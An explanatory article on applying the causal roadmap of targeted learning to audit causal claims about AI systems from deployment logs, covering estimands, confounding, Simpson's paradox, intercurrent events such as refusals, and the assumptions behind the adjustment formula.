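# Auditing claims about AI systems from deployment logs with the causal roadmap of targeted learning

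## What deployment logs hold and what the causal roadmap asks of them

Targeted learning is a branch of statistics for estimating the effects of treatments, policies and other interventions, often from non-experimental data. Its users follow a sequence of steps called the causal roadmap. They first define exactly which effect they want to estimate, then choose an efficient procedure for estimating it. Last, they work out how much the estimate would change if its assumptions were wrong, since not all of them can be checked against data. The roadmap was developed in epidemiology and drug regulation, but it could also structure an audit of claims about AI systems, such as the claim that a new chatbot answers better than the one it replaced, or that a safety change made some kind of harmful reply rarer. The evidence for such claims is often in a deployment log, the record of a running AI system's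 use.

### What a log records and what it leaves out

Logs for systems built on language models typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls (the model's requests to other software), model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. The paper argues that this is too little for high-risk work because it leaves out who delegated what to the system, when a person checked the output, how people repaired misunderstandings and who made the final decision. For example, a hiring tool's log can hold the model's ranking without showing whether the recruiter followed it.

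European law will make logs more common but specifies little of what they must contain. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system once it is on the market. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include details such as the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, an auditor may well find that a log complies with the law but doesn't show whether the output helped anyone.

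Researchers outside the companies mostly work with public collections, which hold less information. *WildChat* (2024) contains more than a million real conversations from a free chatbot service that needed no account. The release omits personal information, gives IP addresses only in hashed form (scrambled into codes), and gives locations no finer than the state. A hashed address doesn't reliably identify one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used an enlarged version of the collection to follow users over time, after excluding 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. These were under 0.2% of the addresses but held about a fifth of the conversations. That left 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or roughly 1.4 per address, which is very little history for tracking the same people from one model to the next. The number of daily conversations also spikes sharply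 towards the end of the data, so a before-and-after comparison that spans a spike may be comparing two different groups of users.

Small technical fields matter too. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, using WildChat and a second public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. For each reply, WildChat records the exact model version and the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers. It came from a site where users could change the temperature, but the site never stored the value they picked, so two conversations listed under the same model may have come from systems with different settings.

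Neither collection records whether an answer helped. Kireyev instead used something the logs do contain, whether the user wrote again after the first reply. This measure is ambiguous because people may write again out of interest or because the first reply didn't help. In one pool of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, refusals seemed to raise the share of users who wrote again by 8 percentage points. The estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users retrying the request that the model had just refused.

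### Three kinds of claim

How serious these omissions are depends on the claim. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, sort data science tasks into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Causal claims fall under counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what the world would have looked like had something been different.

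"This behaviour occurs in 1% of chats" is a descriptive claim. It needs a definition of the behaviour, a reliable way of counting it, and a statement of which chats make up the total. The last is easy to overlook. For example, OpenAI publishes figures on what people use ChatGPT for, most recently from messages sent in September 2026. These figures cover only individual plans, not enterprise accounts or the company's coding product, Codex, so they probably underrepresent business and technical use, as OpenAI notes. The percentages can be right for the chats they cover and wrong for "ChatGPT use" as a whole. Causes matter even for descriptive claims. Saddiki and Balzer (2019) point out in *A Primer on Causality in Data Science* that a simple estimate of how common something is goes wrong when the thing itself affects who drops out of the data or how it is measured.

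A predictive claim might be "a chat that opens this way will probably end in a complaint". An analyst can check it by holding back some of the records, predicting their outcomes, and counting how many predictions were right. Hernán and colleagues observe that once someone has chosen the inputs, the output and a measure of success, an algorithm can do the rest. This doesn't require identifying why the complaint happens, so an analyst can't use the predictions alone to decide what to change. Their example is a model in which earlier hospital stays are a good predictor of death in heart patients. Nobody would conclude from it that hospitals should stop admitting these patients.

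The claim that a new model made a behaviour rarer is causal. Suppose the behaviour's rate falls from 1% to 0.6% in the month after a launch. Both rates can be correct and the claim still false, because it depends on what the rate would have been with the old model for the same users in the same month. No log records that rate, so an estimate of it can't be scored against held-out data. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can quantify the accuracy of a causal inference from observational data, however large or clean the data are. Some of the support for a causal claim has to come from knowledge about how the data arose.

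Lacking that knowledge is especially bad at a launch. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), written from inside Google, describes how a new version's release coincides with marketing campaigns, press coverage, growing customer awareness and seasonal changes. Everyone also tends to get the new version at once, so no users remain on the old one for comparison.

### Two models and 10,000 requests

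A causal claim can be wrong even when every count in the log is right. In a made-up example, a company runs a large and a small language model behind a router, software that decides which model handles each request. Of 10,000 requests, half are easy and half are hard, and the router sends most of the hard ones to the large model.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 1,000, of which 95% succeed | 4,000, of which 90% succeed |
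| Hard requests | 4,000, of which 60% succeed | 1,000, of which 50% succeed |
| All requests | 5,000, of which 67% succeed | 5,000, of which 82% succeed |

The large model is 15 points worse overall, but 5 points better on easy requests and 10 points better on hard ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A manager who looked only at the overall result might retire the better model. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reversal, without the numbers, as its standard example of how logged data mislead.

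Potential outcomes notation shows what went wrong. Let A be 1 if a request went to the large model and 0 if it went to the small one, and let Y be 1 if the request succeeded and 0 if it failed. Each request has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the large model handles it, and Y(0) is the outcome if the small model does. The effect on that request is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean over all requests, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. The log holds only one of the two outcomes for each request. Replay, a fresh run of the other model on the stored request, can supply the missing reply but not the user's reaction to it, because the user never saw it.

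So the raw comparison uses different requests to fill the two halves, and a line of algebra (add and subtract the same term) shows the price:

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1] + { E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0] }

The left side is the raw difference, −15 points. The first term on the right is the real effect on the requests that the large model received. The term in braces compares how the *small* model would have done on the two groups of requests, so it doesn't depend on the large model's quality. If the groups differ only in difficulty, that term is easy to work out. The small model would have succeeded on 58% of the large model's requests (90% of the 1,000 easy ones and 50% of the 4,000 hard ones), against 82% of its own, a difference of −24 points. The real effect on the large model's requests is therefore +9 points, and 9 − 24 gives the misleading −15.

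The term in braces is the bias from confounding, which arises when something, here difficulty, influences both the treatment and the outcome. Hernán and colleagues explain it with smoking in pregnancy. Women who smoke while pregnant also differ from those who do not in drinking, diet and access to prenatal care, all of which affect whether the infant survives, so an analyst has to adjust for them. But adjusting for every available variable can mislead. Birthweight is associated with both smoking and infant death, but smoking itself lowers it, and analysts who compared only babies of low birthweight got the absurd result that the smokers' babies died less often. Logs contain many variables like birthweight. Conversation length, for example, depends on how good the model's first reply was.

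In the invented example, the router causes the confounding and the log records difficulty. But users often pick the model themselves, for reasons the log doesn't record. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it, and then rates its summaries more favorably. Similarly, how well a programmer knows a project may affect both which coding assistant they choose and whether the fix works.

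Randomisation removes the problem. If the router had assigned each request by coin toss, each model would have received about 2,500 easy and 2,500 hard requests. The raw success rates would have been about 77.5% for the large model and 70% for the other, a difference of 7.5 points. Random assignment balances difficulty without anyone having to measure it. It also balances the user's mood, the hour of the day and anything else left unrecorded, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of requests grows. Petersen and van der Laan (2014) write in *Causal Models and Learning from Data* that a randomly assigned treatment "shares no unmeasured common cause with any other variables". The term in braces therefore averages zero, so the raw difference estimates the effect.

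Companies do run such experiments, called A/B tests, and where one exists it is usually the better evidence. But an experiment is not always practical or possible. Jin and Syrgkanis note that overriding people's choice of model disrupts their work, which keeps these experiments small. Tribbia reports that many companies will not accept the drawbacks of keeping some users on an outdated version. Kireyev adds that testing refusals properly would mean deliberately answering risky requests that the model's policy would turn down, and that a business renting a model through another company's interface cannot change how often the model refuses. No one can now randomise what GPT-4 did in 2023 either. An auditor who arrives after the fact has only the log and whatever is known about how it was produced.

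### Where the roadmap came from

Epidemiologists have long faced that problem, because they can't randomly assign people to smoke. Petersen and van der Laan, two biostatisticians at Berkeley, wrote their paper for epidemiologists and laid out seven steps. The analyst (1) describes what is known about the system in a causal model, often a diagram of arrows between variables, (2) describes the observed data and how they relate to that model, (3) states the causal quantity of interest, (4) asks whether that quantity could be learned from the data, (5) commits to a statistical model and a quantity that can be estimated from the data, (6) estimates that quantity, and (7) interprets the result.

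Much of the roadmap's value comes from separating the causal quantity from the one the data can deliver. The causal estimand is the exact effect someone wants to know, defined in terms of potential outcomes. The statistical estimand stands in for it and can be computed from the distribution of the observed data. For the two models, the causal estimand is the success rate if all 10,000 requests had gone to the large model, minus the rate if all had gone to the small one. The natural statistical estimand is the difference in success rate between the models at each level of difficulty, averaged over the mix of requests. If the router also used something the log lacks, such as the user's subscription, and subscribers' requests succeed more often for other reasons, the two quantities differ. *A Causal Roadmap for Generating High-Quality Real-World Evidence* (Dang, Gruber and colleagues, 2023)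 calls that difference the causal gap. Collecting ten million more requests from the same router would not reduce it.

Petersen and van der Laan point out that once the statistical estimand is written down, there is "nothing causal" about estimating it, so analysts can choose a method on its statistical merits. The causal interpretation of the answer depends on the argument made beforehand. That argument relies on two kinds of assumption, which the paper keeps separate. Some express real knowledge, and others are adopted for convenience because there would be no answer without them. One epidemiologist had complained that causal language makes mere statistics seem more solid than they are. Petersen and van der Laan reply that the best protection against this abuse is a framework that forces people to list their convenient assumptions. The reply is fair, though it depends on the list being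 honest, and they concede that being able to write down a causal graph does not justify exaggerating what anyone knows.

Other versions soon adapted the steps. Saddiki and Balzer put the scientific question first. They explain that the scheme is also called the Targeted Learning Roadmap because it encourages analysts to choose flexible methods that can use machine learning instead of regression formulas chosen out of habit.

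Drug regulators then put the roadmap to a more demanding use. In 2016 the US Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider evidence from ordinary medical records when companies seek new uses for approved drugs. Like deployment logs, these records have no random assignment, people who drop out of the data, and missing fields. *Targeted learning* (Gruber, Phillips and colleagues, 2022), written with FDA funding, cuts the roadmap to five steps. For the estimate, it recommends targeted minimum loss-based estimation (TMLE), which starts with a prediction model and adjusts it to be accurate for the chosen estimand.

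Their first worked case is deliberately easy. The International Stroke Trial of 1991–96 randomised 19,435 patients with suspected strokes to receive aspirin or not, and found that aspirin cut the risk of another stroke within 14 days by 1.1 percentage points. Because aspirin was assigned at random and almost nobody was lost to follow-up, Gruber and colleagues could justify each of the roadmap's assumptions, and they judged the causal gap to be close to zero. The case showed how the methods behave when little can go wrong. The assumptions are much harder to justify with a deployment log, so most of the work is in defending them and examining what happens if they fail.

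The seven-step roadmap of Dang and colleagues followed a meeting in Washington in November 2022, where regulators, companies and academics agreed that investigators needed a single structure for planning such studies. Submissions to regulators lacked the details required to judge them. Under the roadmap, investigators fix the whole analysis in advance, including the sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the conclusion would change if an untestable assumption failed by a given amount. Otherwise, experts who already know the estimate may let it influence their judgement of how much bias is plausible. The process can end in a full study design or in a reasoned decision that the available data cannot support the study. Audits of AI systems need the second option at least as much, because a vendor with a favourable estimate has a strong incentive to publish it.

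For an audit, all these versions can be condensed into three steps. *Invited Discussion on "Randomization Tests to Address Disruptions in Clinical Trials"* (Phillips and van der Laan, 2024), a short comment on clinical trials interrupted by wars and pandemics, has the headings closest to these three steps.

| Audit step | Petersen and van der Laan | Gruber and colleagues | Dang and colleagues | Phillips and van der Laan |
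|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the effect | Steps 1–5 | Steps 1–3 | Steps 1–4 | Defining the estimand |
| Estimate it | Step 6 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Estimation and inference |
| Test the assumptions | Step 7 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Sensitivity analyses |

Step 7 of the version by Dang and colleagues has no row in the table. It compares whole study designs, such as a randomised trial and an analysis of existing records, and applies when an investigator can still choose between them. The steps that do share a row also differ slightly. Gruber and colleagues begin with the statistical model, the set of distributions that the data might have come from, whereas Dang and colleagues leave it until they choose the estimator. The last step in the 2014 paper is about interpretation in general, and sensitivity analysis is one tool for it.

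### How much of this anyone has tried on language models

In the past year, researchers have applied parts of the method to language-model logs. Frauen and colleagues identify decisions, from pretraining through routing to evaluation, that developers could treat as causal questions. They leave open whether adjusting for the prompt and the other logged context is ever enough, and the router example depends on the answer.

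Kireyev goes furthest with real data. The study defines its effect precisely, as the change a refusal makes to the chance that a user writes again, among conversations where the model did refuse. It estimates this effect with a close relative of TMLE and calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. The study covers 15 models. Of the 13 combinations of model and conversation pool with enough data for a precise estimate, seven show refusals lowering the chance that a user writes again by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and six show no distinguishable effect. The design relies on the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request on one occasion and answer a near-identical one on another, which is close to random assignment. This randomness does not determine whether a user gets this year's model or last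 year's, so the design does not carry over to claims that a new version caused some change.

For those claims, Tribbia proposes comparing users of the same version who do different kinds of work. If an update improves coding more than fiction, programmers get a larger improvement than novelists. In simulated data on 100,000 users, the method recovered 81 to 88% of an effect Tribbia had built in, and about all of it after a correction for measurement error. However, real programmers and novelists may diverge over time for unrecorded reasons, which the simulation left out.

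Jin and Syrgkanis are the most pessimistic about using logs alone. They allow for an unrecorded user state that affects both the choice of model and the rating of its output. Under their assumptions, replay and a small randomised experiment are together enough to recover how well each model would do. The comparison is valid without the large observational log, which only makes the estimate more precise.

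No published study appears to have applied the entire roadmap to a claim about a language model using deployment logs. The roadmap has a good record in medicine, but using it for these audits is still a proposal with almost no record. Where users choose their own models for reasons that the logs don't record, Jin and Syrgkanis's result suggests that a credible audit will often need at least a little randomisation.

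## Stating exactly which effect is claimed

"The new assistant helps customers" could refer to dozens of effects, so an auditor has to settle on one before checking anything. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), or E9(R1), published by ICH, the international council in which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. Besides the estimand, E9(R1) defines the estimator, a method of analysis that computes a value for the estimand from data, and the estimate, the resulting value. In the router example, comparing the models at each level of difficulty and averaging the differences is an estimator, and the 7.5 points it gives is an estimate.

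ICH asks analysts to work in that order and warns against letting the method of analysis determine the estimand. Many instead run a regression, find the coefficient on "new model" and call it the effect. Suppose the router splits the 5,000 easy requests evenly but sends 98% of the 5,000 hard ones to the large model. The large model is still 5 points better on easy requests and 10 points better on hard ones, so its average effect over all requests is still 7.5 points. But a linear regression of success on model and difficulty gives about 5.4.

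The regression reports a single number for both kinds of request, and it weights each kind by

n × p × (1 − p)

where n is the number of requests of that kind and p is the share that went to the large model. Easy requests get a weight of 5,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1,250, and hard ones get 5,000 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 98. The formula favours the requests that the router split most evenly, because they allow the most precise comparison. So 5.4 is the average effect for a population in which 93% of requests are easy. Nobody asked about that population, and the analyst may not notice that the formula chose it.

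Medical researchers have the same habit, according to *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026). They ask vaguely about the association between a treatment and an outcome, fit a sophisticated model, and report, for example, that the hazard ratio is 0.73. The hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, but it is often unclear what decision this number could inform.

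### Writing the claim as a trial

Two checklists help to make a claim precise. E9(R1) lists four attributes of an estimand: the treatments, the population, the variable measured for each patient, and the summary that compares the groups. The other is the protocol of a target trial, the randomised experiment that would answer the question and that researchers try to imitate with observational data. The table fills in both for an invented claim, "the new version of our coding assistant helps programmers fix more bugs".

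| E9(R1) attribute | Target trial component | The coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Eligibility criteria | Accounts active on at least five days in the four weeks before launch |
| Treatment | Treatment strategies | New version or old version as the default, with users free to reject its suggestions |
| None | Assignment | At random, by account, on launch day |
| Variable | Outcome | Bugs fixed, as confirmed by the project's own tests |
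| None | Start and end of follow-up | Launch day to day 28 |
| Population-level summary | Causal contrast | Difference in the average number of bugs fixed per account, whether or not people kept using the version they got |

Neither checklist has a row for the unit, since in a drug trial it is nearly always a patient. A log offers several possible units, and the choice can reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose one person has 90 conversations with a chatbot and ten others have one each. A new version raises the success rate by 10 points for the heavy user and lowers it by 10 points for everyone else. The average effect is +8 points over conversations but about −8 points over users. Counting single messages can also mislead, because a model that asks clarifying questions may look worse per message and still solve more problems per conversation. If the claim is about a company's costs, the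 unit should be the company, since a programmer who fixes more bugs may just make more work for the colleagues who review the fixes.

The alternatives being compared need to be specified just as carefully. "Better" might mean better than the old version, a competitor's product or no AI at all. Hernán and colleagues say each treatment strategy should be described in detail. Their example for a diabetes drug includes when to adjust the dose and which side effects justify stopping. A similar description of an AI assistant would include its default settings, whether it remembers earlier conversations, and when it hands a task to a larger model.

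The choice of summary measure also affects which requests seem to benefit most. In the router example, the large model reduced failures from 50% to 40% on hard requests and from 10% to 5% on easy ones. The absolute reduction was larger on hard requests (10 points against 5), but the relative reduction was larger on easy requests (a half against a fifth). A vendor could truthfully say that the model helps most with either kind of request, depending on the measure.

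### Users who switch, quit or meet a refusal

People rarely stick to the treatment they start with. ICH calls an event after the start of treatment "intercurrent" if it affects what the outcome means or whether the outcome exists. Medical examples include stopping a drug, adding another one, and dying. In a deployment log, a user may switch models, quit, or get a refusal.

Missing data are a separate matter. A programmer who abandons the assistant still fixes some number of bugs, and the auditor has to decide whether those bugs count. If the programmer opens a new account and the old record goes silent, the outcome exists but the log has lost it. Dang and colleagues make this explicit in their formula for a yes-or-no outcome:

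P(Y(a=1, c=0) = 1) − P(Y(a=0, c=0) = 1)

Here a is the treatment, and c=0 means that nobody's outcome is missing. The estimand is defined for a study with complete records, even though some records in the real study will be incomplete.

E9(R1) gives five strategies for intercurrent events. They lead to different questions about a programmer who goes back to the old version after a week.

| Strategy | What the analyst does about the switch |
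|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Counts every bug fixed in the 28 days, with either version |
| Hypothetical | Estimates how many bugs the programmer would have fixed without switching |
| Composite variable | Treats the switch itself as a bad outcome |
| While on treatment | Counts only the bugs fixed before the switch |
| Principal stratum | Studies only people who would have stayed with either version |

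Refusals show how much this choice can matter. Suppose two versions of a model each get the same 100 requests. The old version refuses 10 of them, and the new version refuses those 10 and 10 more. Each version succeeds on 60 of the 80 requests that both answer, and the old version also succeeds on 3 of the 10 that only it answers.

If a refusal counts as a failure (the composite strategy), the new version is 3 points worse, at 60% compared with 63%. On the requests that both versions would answer (a principal stratum), they tie at 75%. But a vendor who divides each version's successes by the number of requests it answered gets 75% for the new version and 70% for the old, a 5-point improvement. This improvement appears only because the new version refuses some hard requests that the old one answered, so they don't count in its average. ICH warns against this comparison because the two groups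 contain different cases.

### The argument over E9(R1)

Hernán and colleagues argue that the target trial does everything E9(R1) does, and more clearly. They object, among other things, that under E9(R1) investigators consider events such as stopping treatment before they have fully described the treatment strategy. But whether stopping is a departure depends on the strategy. If the protocol tells patients to stop when they have serious side effects, a patient who stops for that reason has followed it, while one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. Likewise, someone who moves a difficult task to a larger model is following the strategy "start small and escalate" but departing from "use only the small model".

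They also argue that some of the five strategies don't define a usable effect. They classify "while on treatment" as an estimator because it specifies which data to keep. Working backwards from that estimator, they find that when people stop treatment, it corresponds to the effect of everyone continuing regardless of side effects. They say it also relies on the implausible assumption that those who stopped would have fared like those who continued. The principal stratum strategy does define an effect, but it is hard to act on because nobody can identify in advance the group it applies to.

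ICH gives a reason for using the while-on-treatment strategy: terminally ill patients may die while taking a drug that only relieves symptoms, and it is sensible to ask how well the drug worked until then. The result should usually come with information on how long people stayed on each treatment. The principal stratum strategy suits a vaccine researcher who may want to know whether vaccination makes infections milder among people who would catch the disease even after being vaccinated. ICH acknowledges that such analyses usually need strong assumptions.

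Defenders of E9(R1) can also point to misunderstandings it would have prevented. *Use of Estimands in Target Trial Emulation* (Abellan, 2024), a presentation from the European Medicines Agency, describes a trial of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin. The company and the regulator agreed on the patients, the drug, the comparison, the outcome and the 24-week period. But the company discarded measurements taken after patients received extra "rescue" medication, and the regulator kept them. So the company was estimating the drug's effect without rescue medication, while the regulator was estimating its effect with rescue medication as needed. They discovered this only when the regulator assessed the results. Abellan proposes using E9(R1) within the target trial, so that the people designing it have to name events like rescue medication.

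The example shows a problem with vague protocols more than with the target trial, since a full protocol would also have specified what happens when a patient needs rescue medication. Hernán and colleagues accept that the two frameworks often specify the same estimand with its parts arranged differently. In PHUSE's *An Introduction to the Estimand and Target Trial Emulation (TTE) Frameworks Q&A* (2025), a speaker likewise treats the five strategies as changes to the treatment, population or outcome that don't need a separate attribute.

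For an audit, it makes sense to write the target trial first and then check it for gaps against E9(R1)'s list of intercurrent events. The criticism of "while on treatment" is especially relevant to logs, because companies routinely report averages per active user. If a bad update drives away the unhappiest users, the average rating among those who remain can go up. The criticism of principal strata is weaker for refusals, because an auditor can replay a stored request to see whether each version would refuse it, whereas no doctor can give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. That criticism remains strong for people's choices, such as quitting.

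### What "the civil chatbot improves attitudes" could mean

Conversations raise a harder problem, because the user helps to create the treatment. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to discuss politics with a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then ask for their views on democratic institutions. "The civil chatbot improves attitudes" could then refer to any of these effects:

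| Effect of | What the comparison changes | Is randomising the chatbot enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The condition a person is put in | Yes |
| Policy | The rules by which the chatbot replies throughout | Yes, if the rules stay the same for everyone |
| Whole conversation | The full exchange, word for word | No |
| Feature | How civil the exchange was | No |
| Exposure | How much civility built up over the exchange | No |
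| Message | One reply, with everything before it held fixed | No |

The first two differ when a condition combines several things, such as a scripted opening line and instructions for the rest of the chat. The policy effect also requires that no one's conversation changes the chatbot the next person uses. Such changes could happen if the system keeps learning while in use.

To explain the last four rows, Fresh and Shin describe a therapist and an internet troll who both get the uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms it down and has a fairly civil conversation, while the troll insults it and things escalate. If, to use invented numbers, half the participants are like the therapist and always rate democratic institutions at 70 out of 100, and the other half are like the troll and always rate them at 40, then civility has no effect on anybody's rating. Yet among people assigned to the uncivil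 chatbot, those who had civil conversations score 30 points higher than those who had uncivil ones. The randomisation worked perfectly, and the groups assigned to each chatbot both average 55, but it didn't randomise who had which kind of conversation.

Even randomly assigning individual messages wouldn't isolate the effect of civility. An uncivil message may also be more emotional, or make the speaker seem less expert, and any of these could change someone's attitude. Fresh and Shin call this feature bundling. How civil a message seems also depends on context, since "I understand your concern" can sound sincere after a friendly exchange and sarcastic after a string of dismissive replies. And some comparisons have no data, because a chatbot instructed to be civil may never send an uncivil message after a long, warm conversation.

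Fresh and Shin suggest randomising closer to the effect of interest, for instance by choosing the chatbot's next message at random at a particular turn. This identifies the effect of the message, but only at the points where the researchers intervene. A log from ordinary use usually provides weaker evidence than any of these experiments, because users weren't assigned to a chatbot at random. An analyst who compares polite and rude conversations in such a log has to account for both which users chose the chatbot and who steered the conversation.

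### Access and use at Alibaba

The same gap between what people are assigned and what they do appears in workplaces. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer-service agents at Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. Agents with access used the assistant in 21.5% of their chats, and 17.9% of these agents never used it.

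The effect of access to the tool and the effect of using it are different estimands. The first compares all agents who were offered the tool, including those who ignored it, with all agents who weren't. The second concerns chats in which agents sent or edited the tool's suggestions.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
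| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 out of 5 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Average rating out of 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In its simplest form, the calculation that links the two columns is a division:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use caused by access

If access improves ratings by 0.042 on average and changes only about 23% of the work, the improvement in that 23% must average about 0.18. Ni and colleagues used a regression version of this calculation, which also adjusts for differences between agents and between days. The result applies to agents who used the tool because they were given access, and is little evidence about agents who would ignore it anyway.

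The division is valid only if access affects customers through use alone. As a check, Ni and colleagues looked at the agents who had access but never used the tool and found no significant effects. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because an agent who read a suggestion and then typed a reply from scratch counted as not using the tool, even if the suggestion helped. If this was common, the estimated effects of use are too high.

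Agents with lower ratings before the experiment used the tool more, so simply comparing heavy and light users in the log would have made the tool look less helpful than it was. Randomly assigning access avoids this problem.

The right estimand depends on the decision. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool should expect roughly the 8.2% improvement in diagnosis time, since staff will ignore many of its suggestions. The 32.3% figure, which a vendor would prefer to quote, is more relevant to deciding whether persuading staff to use the tool is worthwhile.

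The choice of population also matters. Access raised average ratings by 0.81 for the fifth of agents with the lowest prior ratings and lowered them by 0.28 for the top fifth. These figures need more caution than the overall averages, because unusually high or low ratings tend to move back towards the average even without access. They also cover only newcomers, so the top fifth does not include the company's veterans.

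### What the model writes and what people do next

Alibaba's customers were happier, but they came back with the same problem just as often. It would therefore have been right to claim that the tool pleases customers, but wrong to claim that it solves more of their problems. Ni and colleagues suggest that customers came back as often as before because the company had not changed its rules on what agents could offer.

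Many claims about AI concern an even earlier point, the text a model produces. "The new version writes fewer insecure lines of code" is a claim about outputs, whereas "Companies that use it have fewer break-ins" is about what happens after programmers review, change and use the code. The first can be true and the second false if programmers respond to a better model by checking its work less. Existing terms make the two easy to confuse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND uses "uplift" for any increase in human performance from access to AI, whereas OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between model versions. The paper proposes that every causal claim name the people and task, the kind of AI access, the human outcome, the alternative and the period studied, along with the size of the effect and its uncertainty. A claim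 that can't be stated in this form usually goes beyond what the study showed.

Claims about outputs also need a stated population. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work by the US standards agency, separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of questions the test is meant to represent. Running a model on the same questions many times can give an almost exact estimate of benchmark accuracy, but it can't remove the uncertainty about generalised accuracy, because the questions are only a sample. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

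An auditor working from a log faces the same choice. With a complete record of last month's requests and a reliable way to score the replies, the auditor can calculate last month's failure rate with no sampling error. The failure rate on other requests of the same kind is a different estimand, and the margin of error in estimating it depends on how many requests the log contains and how much they vary.

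## What must hold before a log can reveal an effect

Even a precisely stated effect refers to outcomes that nobody recorded. In the router example, E[Y(1)] is the average outcome if every request had gone to the large model, but 5,000 requests went to the small one. If certain assumptions hold, the adjustment formula replaces this average with one that an auditor can compute from the log.

### The adjustment formula

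Saddiki and Balzer derive the formula in three steps. Let a be the model of interest, A the model that actually handled a request, Y the outcome, and W everything the log holds about the request and the user from before the assignment. The derivation starts by sorting requests into groups with the same W:

E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y(a) | W=w] × P(W=w)

The sum runs over all values w. This step needs no assumption, because an overall average always equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. The next step keeps only the requests in each group that model a handled:

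E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y(a) | A=a, W=w] × P(W=w)

This is true if exchangeability holds: given the measured variables, the groups compared do not differ in anything else that affects the outcome. It also requires positivity, which means that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each alternative, or P(A=a | W=w) > 0 for every w that occurs. Otherwise some groups contain no requests to average. The last step swaps the potential outcome for the recorded one:

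E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y | A=a, W=w] × P(W=w)

The swap relies on consistency, the assumption that the treatment is defined well enough for the observed outcome to be the outcome under that treatment. The notation Y(a) also rules out interference, in which one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome.

In the router example, W is difficulty, and half of all requests are easy. The formula gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5% for the large model and 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% for the small one, the same rates as if a coin toss had assigned each request to a model. The raw comparison used the same four success rates but weighted them by the mix of requests each model received.

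### Why a bigger log doesn't help

If exchangeability fails, the formula still produces a number, but the number is no longer E[Y(a)]. The difference is the causal gap, and for a single model some algebra gives

gap = Σ P(W=w) × P(A≠a | W=w) × { E[Y(a) | A=a, W=w] − E[Y(a) | A≠a, W=w] }

Within each group, the formula multiplies the share of requests that went elsewhere by how much worse model a would have done on them than on the requests it received. No log contains this difference, because it depends on model a's results on requests it never received. The number of requests doesn't appear in the formula.

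Suppose two models are equally good. Half the users are enthusiasts who approve of 90% of replies from either model, and half are sceptics who approve of 70%. Enthusiasts choose the new model 80% of the time and sceptics choose it 20% of the time, but the log doesn't record which group a user belongs to. The new model's approval rate is then 86% and the old one's is 74%, a difference of 12 points when the true effect is zero. The margin of error on that difference is about 3.5 points with 1,000 ratings per model and about 0.1 with a million, so a larger log makes the wrong answer look more certain.

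Frauen and colleagues make the same point about AI judges that favour long replies. Without human ratings for comparison, judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. Closing the gap between the estimate and the true effect requires a different kind of data, such as a record of the missing variable or some randomly assigned requests. Sensitivity analysis can bound this gap, but only with an assumption from outside the log about how strong a hidden factor could be.

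### How requests reach a model

Users choose models partly by task, and the task also affects whether the model succeeds. Anthropic (2026) studied a week of Claude use in February 2026, when Opus was its most capable class of model. People with paid accounts used Opus for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. For each extra $10 in the hourly wage a task would normally earn, the share of Opus use was 1.5 percentage points higher on the website and 2.8 points higher among developers who reached Claude through their own software. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the better-paid tasks are longer, a raw comparison of success rates would make Opus look worse than it is.

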